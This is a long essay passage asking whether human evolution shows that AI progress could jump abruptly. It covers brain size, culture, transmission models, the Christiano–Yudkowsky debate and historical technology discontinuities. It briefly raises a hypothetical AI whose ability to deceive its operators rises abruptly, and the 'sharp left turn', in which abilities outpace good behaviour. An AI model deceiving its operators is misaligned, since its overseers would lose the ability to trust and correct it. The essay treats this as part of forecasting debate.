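Human fitness hardly jumped at all if we measure it by population growth. The population grew from 5 million to 8 billion over 12,000 years, or 480 generations, which is an average of 1.5% per generation. Earlier growth was slower, at about 0.001%. Growth did surge in the late 1960s, when world population was increasing by 2% a year, but many of the most technologically advanced countries now have too few births to replace their populations. Yudkowsky notes that John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people ever, had only one child.

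The bacteria that evolved the ability to eat citrate followed a similar course. They had an advantage of a percent or two at first, and their population later grew large. In both cases the environment could suddenly support many more individuals.

Human dominance grew enormously. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that people and livestock make up about 96% of the total weight of mammals on Earth, with wild mammals making up the other 4%. Before farming there was no livestock, and humans were a tiny part of the total.

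Intelligence is the hardest to judge, because modern adults have had years of teaching. No chimpanzee could design a bridge as an engineer can, but an equally gifted person who grew up 50,000 years ago couldn't either. To find out how much individual ability rose, we need evidence about brains, and about behaviour that depends as little as possible on schooling.

### Do bigger brains bring returns of their own?

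In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky writes that most of humans' improvement over chimpanzees was "almost certainly algorithmic", so we can learn little from the fourfold difference in brain size (his figure). If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, he argues, evolution would have done it sooner, since the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection.

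In Gingerich's data, brain size changed by an estimated 0.15 or so standard deviations per generation, up or down. If every change had been an increase, the whole increase since *Australopithecus* would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or about 2,200 years. No population could sustain that rate, because it would run out of suitable genetic variation. But the real increase took over 120,000 generations, so larger brains can't have brought a large net benefit for most of that time, either because they helped little or because their drawbacks were too great.

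Yudkowsky infers from the growth of brains that improved algorithms increased the benefit of a larger brain, and that more thinking continued to be useful. By his figure, a human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking has no value, selection will favour a smaller brain, which frees energy for other uses. If extra thinking is very valuable, each neuron now provides more benefit for the energy it uses, and selection will favour a larger brain. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, as when more efficient lamps or engines led people to use more fuel.

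A simple formula makes it clearer what this requires. Let N be the number of neurons, e the work each one does, v the value of thinking and p the cost of a neuron:

net benefit = v × ln(e × N) − p × N

Because the benefit is logarithmic, each doubling of the brain adds the same amount, so returns diminish. The best number of neurons is v ÷ p, which does not depend on e, so better algorithms would not change the brain's size. If better algorithms alone caused the brain to grow, returns must therefore have diminished more slowly than logarithmic returns do. This is a strong result, and it favours Yudkowsky's position.

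But the best number of neurons also triples if thinking becomes three times as valuable, or if feeding each neuron takes a third as much effort. Herculano-Houzel argues that feeding them became easier. By her figures, each billion neurons needs about 6 kilocalories a day, so the human brain needs about 516, a quarter of the body's total. She estimates that our lineage has added 60 billion neurons since an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain, and that these need 360 kilocalories a day. Great apes already spend much of the day eating and probably couldn't get that much more energy from their diet. Cooked food gives more energy in less time, so she thinks fire may have made the increase possible. Archaeologists disagree about whether people controlled fire early enough.

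Yudkowsky thinks the record refutes the idea that human intelligence needed a hundredfold increase in hardware, but that it can't be used to calculate the return on each added neuron. It also doesn't explain why brains stopped growing. Large heads make birth dangerous, but some people have much larger heads than average, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. He concludes that recent selection for brain size alone has not been strong. A 25% larger brain can't be enough for superintelligence, because some living people have one.

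### More neurons, arranged in the usual way

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that humans have about as many neurons as one would expect in any primate with a brain of that size. The human cortex makes up over 80% of the brain's mass but contains only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to other mammals'. These counts make the human brain look less unusual than it did when neuroscientists were searching it for something special that would explain human abilities.

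Primates do have an advantage, which is much older than humans. A rodent species with ten times as many brain neurons as another has a brain about 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are also larger. A primate species with ten times as many has a brain only 10 or 11 times as heavy. A rodent with a 1.5 kg brain would have about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the human number. As with citrate, an earlier change made the later one worthwhile, because each gram of brain that human ancestors added brought more neurons than it would have brought a rodent.

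The introduction to *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), an interview by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, describes the human brain as remarkable in its number of neurons but not in its cellular make-up. This may still be compatible with Yudkowsky's belief that most of the difference lies in algorithms, because Herculano-Houzel's method dissolves brain tissue and counts the nuclei, which destroys all evidence of how the neurons were connected. Two brains with the same number of neurons could be wired for quite different things, including language.

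Total neuron counts also fail to rank species sensibly. African elephants have 257 billion neurons, three times as many as humans, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Herculano-Houzel therefore compares neurons in the cortex, where humans have far more than elephants. Whales may be an exception. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports that one counting method gives over 37 billion neurons for the cortex of a pilot whale, more than twice the human number, but the paper puts the expected number at around 3 billion. Even among primates, the evidence that neuron numbers determine ability is ambiguous, according to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*.

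If the number of neurons explains the human lead, then tripling it was enough to turn a forest ape into a species capable of nuclear physics, and the return on brain size must be very steep at some point. That would support Yudkowsky's general argument but count against his view that hardware was the minor part. It would also leave the timing unexplained, since Neanderthals had an estimated 76 to 90 billion neurons but never built a town.

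### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

If culture explains most of the difference, young children should be about as good as apes at most things but far better at learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues published the best-known test of this idea. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as finding a reward under a cup that had moved or choosing the larger of two amounts. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or getting a reward out of a tube after watching a person do it.

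On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, children succeeded 74% of the time, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. Herrmann's group argued for the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, which is that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills later help them with everything else. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led on both sets of tasks.

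The comparison calls for caution, partly because the experimenters were human, which may have made the social tasks easier for children. The chimpanzees were also about ten years old on average (*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*), so the test compared toddlers with animals near adulthood. Despite the equal scores at two and a half, most children would do far better than any chimpanzee by age ten. By then they would have both more schooling and more mature brains, and the test can't separate the effects of the two.

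Tests of other species have raised doubts about the tasks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like apes. Ravens have also scored much like apes. If a macaque with 6.4 billion neurons and a chimpanzee with over four times as many get similar scores, the tasks may be too coarse to pick up differences in general intelligence. That would make the tie between chimpanzees and children weaker evidence that their general intelligence is similar. The gap in social skills between chimpanzees and children may also be smaller than it looked. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes later experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards where someone wrongly believed an object was, as if tracking that person's belief.

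If learning from others favours the evolution of better brains, a more sociable species should be better at solving problems alone. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo orangutans from Sumatra, where wild orangutans are sociable, with others from Borneo, where they are more solitary. The Sumatran animals solved problems better. That fits the hypothesis, but some other difference between the two species could explain the result.

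### Henrich's loop between brains and culture

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, gives the fullest cultural account in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that individual humans are not very good at surviving by intelligence alone. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and began to eat nardoo, a fern that local people ate regularly. They didn't know the full method of preparing it, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They ate plenty, grew weaker and died. Local people had developed the method over generations and could follow it without knowing why it worked.

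*Cumulative culture* is knowledge of this sort, which grows because people learn from others and add to what they learned. In Henrich's account, it changed human genes. Once a group had useful skills such as cooking and toolmaking, children who learned them well survived more often, so selection favoured larger brains and better learners. Better learners preserved and added more skills, which made learning still more valuable. In the formula above, culture raises v, the value of thinking. The accelerating growth that Püschel and colleagues found is consistent with such a loop, as they note, though other causes could also produce it.

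Most species never enter the loop because a large brain for learning wastes energy if there is little to learn, and there is little to learn until large-brained animals have built up a stock of skills. Henrich thinks our ancestors got past this obstacle after they moved from the trees to the ground. Their hands were free for tools, and they could more easily find tools others had left behind. Predators forced them into larger groups, with more individuals to copy. Lasting pairs and wider families then helped mothers raise children who grew slowly. He admits this part of the story is speculative.

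The account also explains why a small genetic difference could matter so much without making any individual a genius, but it works less well as a complete explanation. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a human child, and she learned to say about four words. Viki had access to human culture but could absorb very little of it, so some of the difference must lie in the individual brain.

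### How much does each generation keep?

A simple model can tell us how much better transmission is worth. Let K be the amount a group knows. Each generation keeps a share f of it, loses the rest, and adds a fixed amount c through new discoveries:

K in the next generation = f × K + c

K stops growing when losses equal additions, which happens at

K = c ÷ (1 − f)

| Share kept (f) | Knowledge settles at | Generations to get halfway there from zero |
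|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10c | 7 |
| 99% | 100c | 69 |
| 99.9% | 1,000c | 693 |

Individuals in the bottom row know a hundred times as much as those in the top row because they forget less. They are no more inventive, since c is the same for all. This could be why tests on individuals find modest differences between species that live very differently. West African chimpanzees have been cracking nuts with stones for at least 4,300 years, so they can certainly pass on skills, but a chimpanzee group still has few techniques in total.

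A group can also lose knowledge. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia after the last ice age, and over the following millennia its people stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Henrich argued in 2004 that a population of a few thousand had too few experts to keep passing on difficult skills. In the model, a fall in f from 99% to 98% halves the amount of knowledge a group can hold. Other researchers think the Tasmanians gave up these practices because they no longer needed them.

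So far K has had a ceiling for every value of f, but the ceiling can disappear if knowledge helps people discover more. Suppose each generation adds c plus a share g of what it already knows. Then K is multiplied by f + g each generation before c is added. K still levels off, at c ÷ (1 − f − g), if f + g is below 1, but grows without limit if f + g is above 1. Neutrons in a uranium pile follow the same arithmetic, with the same delay before the two cases look very different. After 480 generations, or 12,000 years, a group that starts from nothing has 381c if f + g is 0.999 and 616c if it is 1.001. After 4,000 generations, or 100,000 years, the first group has levelled off at nearly 1,000c and the second has over 53,000c.

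A visitor who compared the groups early on would have seen two bands of foragers with slightly different toolkits. The long delay between large brains and large populations is therefore not in itself a reason to doubt that brains mattered. More food also supports more people, and more people means more inventors, so g would have risen as groups grew. But nobody has measured f or g for any species, and real knowledge is not a single quantity. The model explains how a long delay could arise, but does not show that it arose this way.

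### Culture moves the steep stage

The cultural account attributes the power of modern humans to accumulated knowledge rather than a leap in individual intelligence, so some people take it as an answer to Yudkowsky. It weakens the claim that a few genes made each brain vastly more capable, but small genetic changes still had huge effects in the end. These changes may have improved learning only slightly, and around the point where f + g equals 1, a slight improvement in learning greatly increased accumulated knowledge.

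How sudden the result is depends on which stage is steep. If genes had directly made individuals able to do science, the first people to carry them could have made rapid progress within a few lifetimes. If the genes only pushed a group past the point where knowledge accumulates, thousands of generations could have passed before the effects were visible from outside. The archaeological record looks far more like slow accumulation. The credit also can't be divided neatly between brains and culture. Without culture a human brain can't produce a reactor, and Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly between brains.

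He had discussed this threshold in 2013 as a possible one-time gain. Going from no sharing of knowledge to 1% sharing might multiply a civilisation's achievements far more than going from 1% to 99%. In that case, a thousand individuals who share a little could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but even perfect sharing would not let a thousand outdo a hundred million who share a little. Whether AI could cross a similar threshold depends on how people build it and what it can already learn from them.

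Against this, Yudkowsky asked why the printing press seemed to bring larger returns than writing or speech, if the greatest gain came from first crossing the threshold. A possible answer from the transmission model is that past the threshold, better transmission still affects how fast knowledge grows, though it no longer decides whether it grows. When f + g is 1.001, knowledge doubles about every 693 generations, and when it is 1.01, about every 70. Printing made copies cheap, so fewer ideas disappeared and more people could build on them. This may have caused a second great acceleration without any change in the human brain.

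## Does evolution's example carry over to people who design for usefulness?

Unlike natural selection, AI developers decide what they want, then build something, test it and keep what works. Christiano's main reply to Yudkowsky rests on this difference. He accepts that small genetic changes led to an enormous increase in human power, but doubts that AI will follow the same pattern.

### Smooth on the target, uneven elsewhere

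Christiano points out that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees that were good at technology, science or building up culture. A chimpanzee's success depends mostly on things like finding food and getting along with its group. A simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore have been within reach for a long time without spreading.

He gives further reasons in a passage that the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). The skills that selection favours can change quickly when a species or its surroundings change, so a nearly worthless trait can soon become valuable. Selection also doesn't favour traits for their future benefits. Culture helps a group enormously over many generations, but selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain very little by passing on what they know.

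Christiano concludes that a process tends to smoothly improve the trait it selects for, while other traits may change abruptly. For example, the number of keys on a typical mobile phone fell from a dozen or more to a few within years of the first popular touchscreen phones. Phone makers selected for sales and didn't care about the number of keys. AI developers select for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily, with weaker but still useful systems appearing before very powerful ones.

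To see how much this could matter, suppose a species' power equals its general mental ability, b, and the capacity to accumulate culture multiplies that power by 100.

| When culture arrives | Power just before | Power just after |
|---|---|---|
| Late, when b is 50 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Early, when b is 1 | 1 | 100 |

Culture multiplies power by 100 in both cases. But if it arrives early, power is still low after the jump, then rises by 100 for each further point of ability until it reaches 5,000. So selecting for usefulness may leave a steep place in design space intact and only make the jump happen earlier, when the rest of the design is too weak for the jump to change the world.

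Christiano expects something like this with universality, his term for, roughly, the ability to keep learning without limit. If universality is very useful, developers will accept slow or expensive systems to get it early, so the first universal AI should be weaker than a human. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky calls this very plausible. But he notes that someone could then run the same design with a hundred times the computing power, and that early universal AI might have abilities no ape ever had, such as writing code. In that case b would start well above 1 and could rise very fast.

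Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about speed. Christiano argues that a new process overtakes an old one when the two are equally fast. Culture would then have overtaken genetic evolution while culture was still slow, and AI would overtake human researchers when its impact took about a year to double, rather than weeks. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory culture and genetic evolution had been equally fast, and nobody can give a date. The slow early growth of human knowledge supports Christiano's view, but AI's rounds of improvement could be far shorter than a human generation.

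### Does existence tell us about order?

Yudkowsky answers that humans are evidence about which minds are possible, regardless of what evolution selected for. Evolution did not first produce a species with 95% of human generality and a tenth of the impact, and he attributes this to how minds work. A commenter on the forum LessWrong adds that if selection for something else happened to produce intelligence, people could stumble on it too, especially if they are looking for it.

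But we can know that a design exists without knowing whether people will find it before or after weaker ones. Suppose steadily improving AI would double the world economy in 15 years. Suppose also that each year researchers have a fixed chance of discovering a design as general as the human brain, which would quickly overtake everything else. The existence of humans is compatible with a yearly chance of 0.1%, which would give the general design a 1.5% chance of arriving before the economy doubles. It is also compatible with a yearly chance of 2%, which would raise that to 26%, or of 10%, which would raise it to 79%.

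*Homo erectus* lasted for more than a million years, so something halfway to a human could work. If nothing halfway could, the order of events in evolution would be a good guide to the order in AI. When Christiano says that someone will train a slightly worse AI before a really powerful one, Yudkowsky replies that *Homo erectus* was "a slightly worse human". It had far less impact than we do, which fits Yudkowsky's argument. Christiano can reply that selection wasn't favouring impact in *Homo erectus* either. Fossils can't settle the disagreement, because evolution never selected early humans for usefulness.

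Selecting for usefulness could even lead developers sooner to designs where small changes bring large gains. Gradient descent changes a network in whichever direction improves its score fastest, so it probably reaches more of these designs than a search that wanders. A LessWrong essay uses this to argue that the human case is at least weak evidence for abrupt progress in AI. However, the argument assumes that evolution was selecting for intelligence. If evolution was wandering until recently, as Christiano believes, the human record mainly shows that progress was fast once selection began to favour intelligence.

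### Simple changes in animals and in AI

Ngo divided the dispute into two questions. The first is whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether people will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. He put the chance of a yes at about 50% for the first and 30% for the second, though he found both questions very hard to make precise.

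A reader pointed out that Christiano's argument seems to depend on a yes to both questions, which would give it only a 15% chance of being right if the answers are independent. Even so, Ngo had become only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. He explained that with each further level of detail, he was less sure the discussion was still about the right thing. Another reader noted that a yes for animals could equally support Yudkowsky, since it means small changes can have large effects. Christiano needs the more specific claim that such changes would have brought gradual progress much earlier if anything had selected for them.

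Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture, and gives very rough probabilities that each is the most important:

| Explanation | Probability | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful until other mental skills are well developed | 40% | Usefulness itself may rise steeply |
| Culture would be useful, but selection does not directly favour it | 45% | Developers who select for it could make gradual progress |
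| Cultural skills are too complex to acquire without other skills | 15% | A missing ability may arrive quickly once the others are in place |

He cites Lewis and Laland's work on copying to support the view that culture isn't useful at first. As in the transmission model, a small improvement has a large effect. Raising the chance of a correct copy from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length of a chain of copies.

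Natural selection might also fail to favor culture even when culture would be useful. A speaker gains nothing from language without listeners, and liars can exploit those who listen. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation, often starting among relatives, so these obstacles can be overcome. Ngo still finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

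Nobody has tried this, but a Soviet experiment offers a hint. Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues began breeding foxes for tameness in 1959. In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues reported that young foxes from this line followed human pointing about as well as dog puppies did, and better than ordinary foxes. This social skill had improved within a few dozen generations although nobody had selected for it. That fits Christiano's view of unselected traits, though following pointing is still far from accumulating culture.

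Ngo is more doubtful that developers will find simple improvements early. Much of the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized simple networks in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. He also suspects that nobody who had seen only chimpanzees would have predicted how much they could gain from cultural learning. AI developers have seen humans, but they still know little about how human intelligence works.

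A long delay in finding an idea matters more if computing power keeps growing in the meantime. In the model, let b stand for computing power and the factor of 100 for an overlooked idea. The later someone finds the idea, the more computing power it multiplies. If ideas and computing power instead substitute for each other, an idea makes less difference when computing power is plentiful, so steady growth in computing power smooths progress even when ideas arrive irregularly. Ngo tentatively guesses that ideas in AI used to substitute for computing power and now mostly multiply its effect.

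One of his footnotes supports Christiano. People can fill the gaps in an AI that does only part of a job, whereas an animal in the wild has to do everything for itself. An incomplete AI can therefore earn money when an equally incomplete animal would die.

### Does the target matter more than the search?

Rohin Shah, commenting on Ngo's essay, objected that the pace of progress depends on what is being selected for, not on how cleverly anyone searches. He would expect gradual progress even if developers searched as blindly as evolution, as long as they kept judging AI by its usefulness. He compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late. Years of physics make algebra easier to learn, so the student's algebra improves suddenly while their physics improves steadily. It would be odd to call this an oversight, because the student had not been trying to learn algebra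 before then.

Ngo replied that culture does eventually raise fitness, so we can just as well say that evolution selected for fitness and did it badly. Shah responded by asking whether a monkey with a little culture would have more children. An animal that learns from others may well have more, since a young chimpanzee that learns to crack nuts gets more food. The benefit of teaching to the teacher is less clear. Selection may therefore have favoured learning but not teaching, which would make Shah and Ngo each partly right.

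Developers don't select for usefulness at every stage either. They train networks to predict text or pass tests, and hope that the resulting skills will be useful elsewhere. Ngo thinks an AI will probably end up with somewhat different abilities from those its developers wanted, which he calls *capabilities misspecification*, and expects this to become a bigger problem as AI becomes more general. Christiano grants that the target of selection often changes within a training process, as it did in evolution, but says it doesn't change across the field as a whole.

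Christiano's reasoning also allows for jumps in abilities that developers don't select for, including dangerous ones. An AI's ability to deceive its operators could rise abruptly while its usefulness rises steadily. The gap between the two is probably limited, because much of what makes AI useful, such as planning and understanding people, would also help it deceive them. Even so, Christiano's reply is less reassuring about danger than about economic output.

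### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, thinks the human case has a specific cause that AI development lacks. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he responds to what Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had named the *sharp left turn*, the idea that AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new fields while its good behaviour fails to keep up.

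An animal's brain adjusts itself throughout life, but nearly everything it has learned disappears when the animal dies. Pope supposes that a brain makes two adjustments a second over a generation of 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

Natural selection changes the genes once per generation. Even if humans pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances by about 126,000 adjustments in that time. Pope concludes that culture advances around 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Our ancestors therefore had a huge overhang, because every brain could learn quickly but almost all of that learning was lost until culture began to preserve it.

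That figure is based on the assumption that a brain's adjustment and a genetic change are equally valuable, and on a guess about the share passed on. But Pope's explanation depends only on the waste having been very large.

He argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to recover. They put most of their computing power into a single large network and use much smaller ones to plan it, rather than training and deleting billions of short-lived networks to make one small change to the design. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Developers usually train new models from scratch, but each uses so much more computing power than the last that the older ones add little to the total. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only 0.1 + 0.01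 + 0.001 + … = 11% as much as the newest.

A critic objected that many other animals also pass on information outside their genes. Pope answers that those channels are already roughly full, so they can't keep adding information over generations. Chimpanzee nut-cracking fits this explanation, since it has lasted for thousands of years without leading to much else.

Another LessWrong essay reaches a similar conclusion from the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Chimpanzees had almost no culture to learn from, whereas language models had the internet from the start, so any improvement in their ability to use written knowledge was immediately useful. The stock of knowledge also stays fairly constant until AI adds substantially to it.

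This differs from human evolution, but it could also make AI's rise faster. Early humans had to build up their knowledge over thousands of generations. An AI that becomes able to understand a field can immediately use everything people have written about it. The essay says that the ability to use human knowledge might rise abruptly, but that this is unlikely because language models had improved steadily.

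### Overhangs that AI might still have

Pope thinks AI could still cause a fast takeoff by contributing to AI research or by gathering new data to learn from, for example in biology experiments. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that these closely resemble the mechanisms in Pope's own account of humans, who worked out how to train other humans and created material for their children to learn from.

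A comment on the *Response* defends Pope on the grounds that situations can look alike but have quite different causes. It cites his example of a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn almost nothing about the safety of their own cars from these explosions.

The important question for AI research, then, is whether it has a large stock of wasted learning to draw on. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly by using AI in research, which suggests that a speedup has begun. A doubling is far less than a 100,000-fold increase, but the speedup may continue.

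Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a fuller reply in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* in January 2025. He agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope leaves out most of what makes culture powerful. People pass on ideas, but they also reject bad ones and keep building on those that survive. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data.

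DeepMind's AlphaZero could improve at chess without human help because the rules determine who has won. A program that checks proofs can provide the same kind of feedback in mathematics. Byrnes argues that people can also judge whether ideas make sense in fields without such a check, such as philosophy, law or business. An AI that could do this in any field, and keep what it learned, could go far beyond existing human knowledge.

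Byrnes thought that the public AI models of the time could not do this to any significant degree, partly because a conclusion reached in one conversation did not permanently change the model. He warned that his examples might soon be out of date. AI has since proved long-standing conjectures, which he said it had not yet done on its own. That is strong evidence about mathematics, but weaker evidence about fields where answers can't be checked as reliably.

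Byrnes replaces evolution with a designer who creates the human brain, leaves it for 100,000 years and comes back. The brain has hardly changed, but humans have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. The comparison suggests that short tests of a new learning method could miss most of its eventual effect. Byrnes still expects the change in AI to be more gradual than a single training run, and mentions perhaps a couple of years. A commenter on Pope's essay had also suggested that a fast takeoff might begin when someone gets language models to learn stably on their own.

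A reader of Byrnes's review expected AI's abilities to keep growing smoothly. The reply was that the lack of a sharp left turn so far doesn't show there will never be one. That is correct, but each smooth year is still some evidence against one, since a jump could have happened that year and didn't.

Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) and predicts that a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will emerge suddenly. He thinks it will use a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered yet, and he cites the human brain as proof that one exists. The small size of the genome gives this some support. At two bits for each of its roughly 3 billion letters, the genome holds about 750 megabytes, which must cover the whole body as well as the brain. But the programs that train today's networks are also short, so a short recipe for intelligence could be one we already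 have.

Computing power could also be an overhang. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky imagines researchers who combine chimpanzee-like perception and memory, add reflection, and get a humanlike mind. They could then make it a hundred times larger by adding processors, which nobody could do with a human brain.

An overhang could matter even if it were much smaller than the one Pope describes. Suppose the effective computing power behind AI normally grows tenfold a year. Finding an overlooked idea that multiplied it by 1,000 would then bring three years of progress at once. AI Impacts requires ten years for a substantial discontinuity, but a three-year jump could still take AI from below human level to above it.

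### Only successful species can ask

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) shows how biased the human example is by comparing two universes, one where most planets with life produce human-level intelligence and one where only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, everyone who investigates finds that evolution produced such intelligence on their own planet.

How much we can learn from our own existence depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each person in a separate room, numbered from 1. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of those rooms, and if it landed tails, you had a 1% chance,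 so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails.

The *self-indication assumption* adds that you should favour possibilities in which more people exist. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads, but your room number cancels this out, so the chances are even.

The self-sampling assumption implies that our existence alone is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, while the self-indication assumption implies that it is overwhelming evidence, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so few facts, so they also look for evidence that doesn't depend on our having evolved.

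Crows, elephants and octopuses evolved impressive abilities independently of humans. Octopuses have memory and use tools, though their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Slides by Shulman list three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the last step from the level of a chimpanzee or crow may be very hard, or the common ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Yudkowsky's example concerns the last step, for which humans are the only known case. The lack of a second case is poor evidence that the step is hard, because humans may have taken the place that another such species would have filled.

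The timing of evolution gives further evidence. Robin Hanson imagines people who have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. If we look only at those who succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will seem to take about equally long. Evolution's very unlikely steps, called *hard steps*, should likewise be spread fairly evenly over a planet's history.

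Suppose there were seven hard steps in four billion years, and the last one produced humans. The chance that another of them also fell within the last six million years is about

6 × 6 million ÷ 4 billion = 0.9%

Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that at most one hard step has occurred since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. If there was none, ordinary selection was enough to get from ape to human. But a single hard step may have been the small change Yudkowsky has in mind, and AI developers could also go a long time without finding its equivalent. In the model with b, that delay would make the eventual jump larger.

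They conclude that observer selection weakens the evolutionary case for AI's feasibility only moderately, or not at all under the self-indication assumption. It also does little to weaken the claim that a small change can have large effects, because the change in our ancestors was equally small whether or not it took great luck. But observer selection does make human evolution weak evidence about how easily anyone can find such a change.

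### What the analogy requires

Even if Christiano and Pope are right, human evolution is still an example of small design changes that eventually had very large effects. It has to meet stricter conditions to be good evidence that AGI will arrive abruptly. Some of those conditions concern AI development, and these have the least support because facts about apes hardly bear on them.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
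|---|---|---|
| Small genetic changes greatly increased what humans could achieve | Brains tripled in size without a new basic layout | Most of the effect came much later, through culture, and nobody knows how many changes it took |
| The cause was how minds work, not a late change in what selection favoured | Slightly better copying can make culture much more valuable | Ngo thought it slightly likelier that selection had neglected culture |
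| AI will meet a similar steep place | Byrnes infers an undiscovered core of intelligence from the human brain | AI developers start from different designs, and language models had human culture from the start |
| Developers will reach it late, when computing power and other abilities have built up | The field neglected neural networks for years | Developers select for usefulness and have humans as an example |
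| A large stock of unused ability will be waiting | Computing power and written knowledge are plentiful, and AI may learn to build on its own ideas | Pope finds no equivalent of the learning that animals lose at death |
| Finding the steep place will not take extraordinary luck | Shulman and Bostrom infer at most one hard step since the common ancestor | That one step could be the decisive one |
| Weaker AI will not transform the world first | *Homo erectus* had little impact | People can fill the gaps in incomplete AI, and nothing selected *Homo erectus* for usefulness |

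## How often has technology jumped, and do incentives smooth the jumps?

Christiano expects people to approach a useful goal in steady steps. If he is right, the history of technology should contain few jumps, and the fewest in the things people most want to improve. In 2018 AI Impacts had verified only about five advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and called such jumps rare. The list in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) had grown to 63 events by its last major update, in 2020.

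### Ten clear jumps

The researchers collected about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. According to AI Impacts, they had no formal procedure for choosing among these. They favoured cases that looked likely to contain a jump and had easily found data, and they left around 50 suggestions unexamined or unfinished. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to syphilis deaths.

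In these trends they found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were worth at least a century. Many came from sparse or noisy records. With one figure for book production every 50 or 100 years, for example, a new figure can easily land a century ahead of the curve by chance. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Fourteen of the century-sized jumps passed, and ten events had caused them:

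| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
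| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Some of these jumps had little practical value. Grace describes the 1858 telegraph, which took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away and threw its shells 25 miles up, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Penicillin changed medicine, but it did not cause a ten-year jump in reducing American syphilis cases or deaths.

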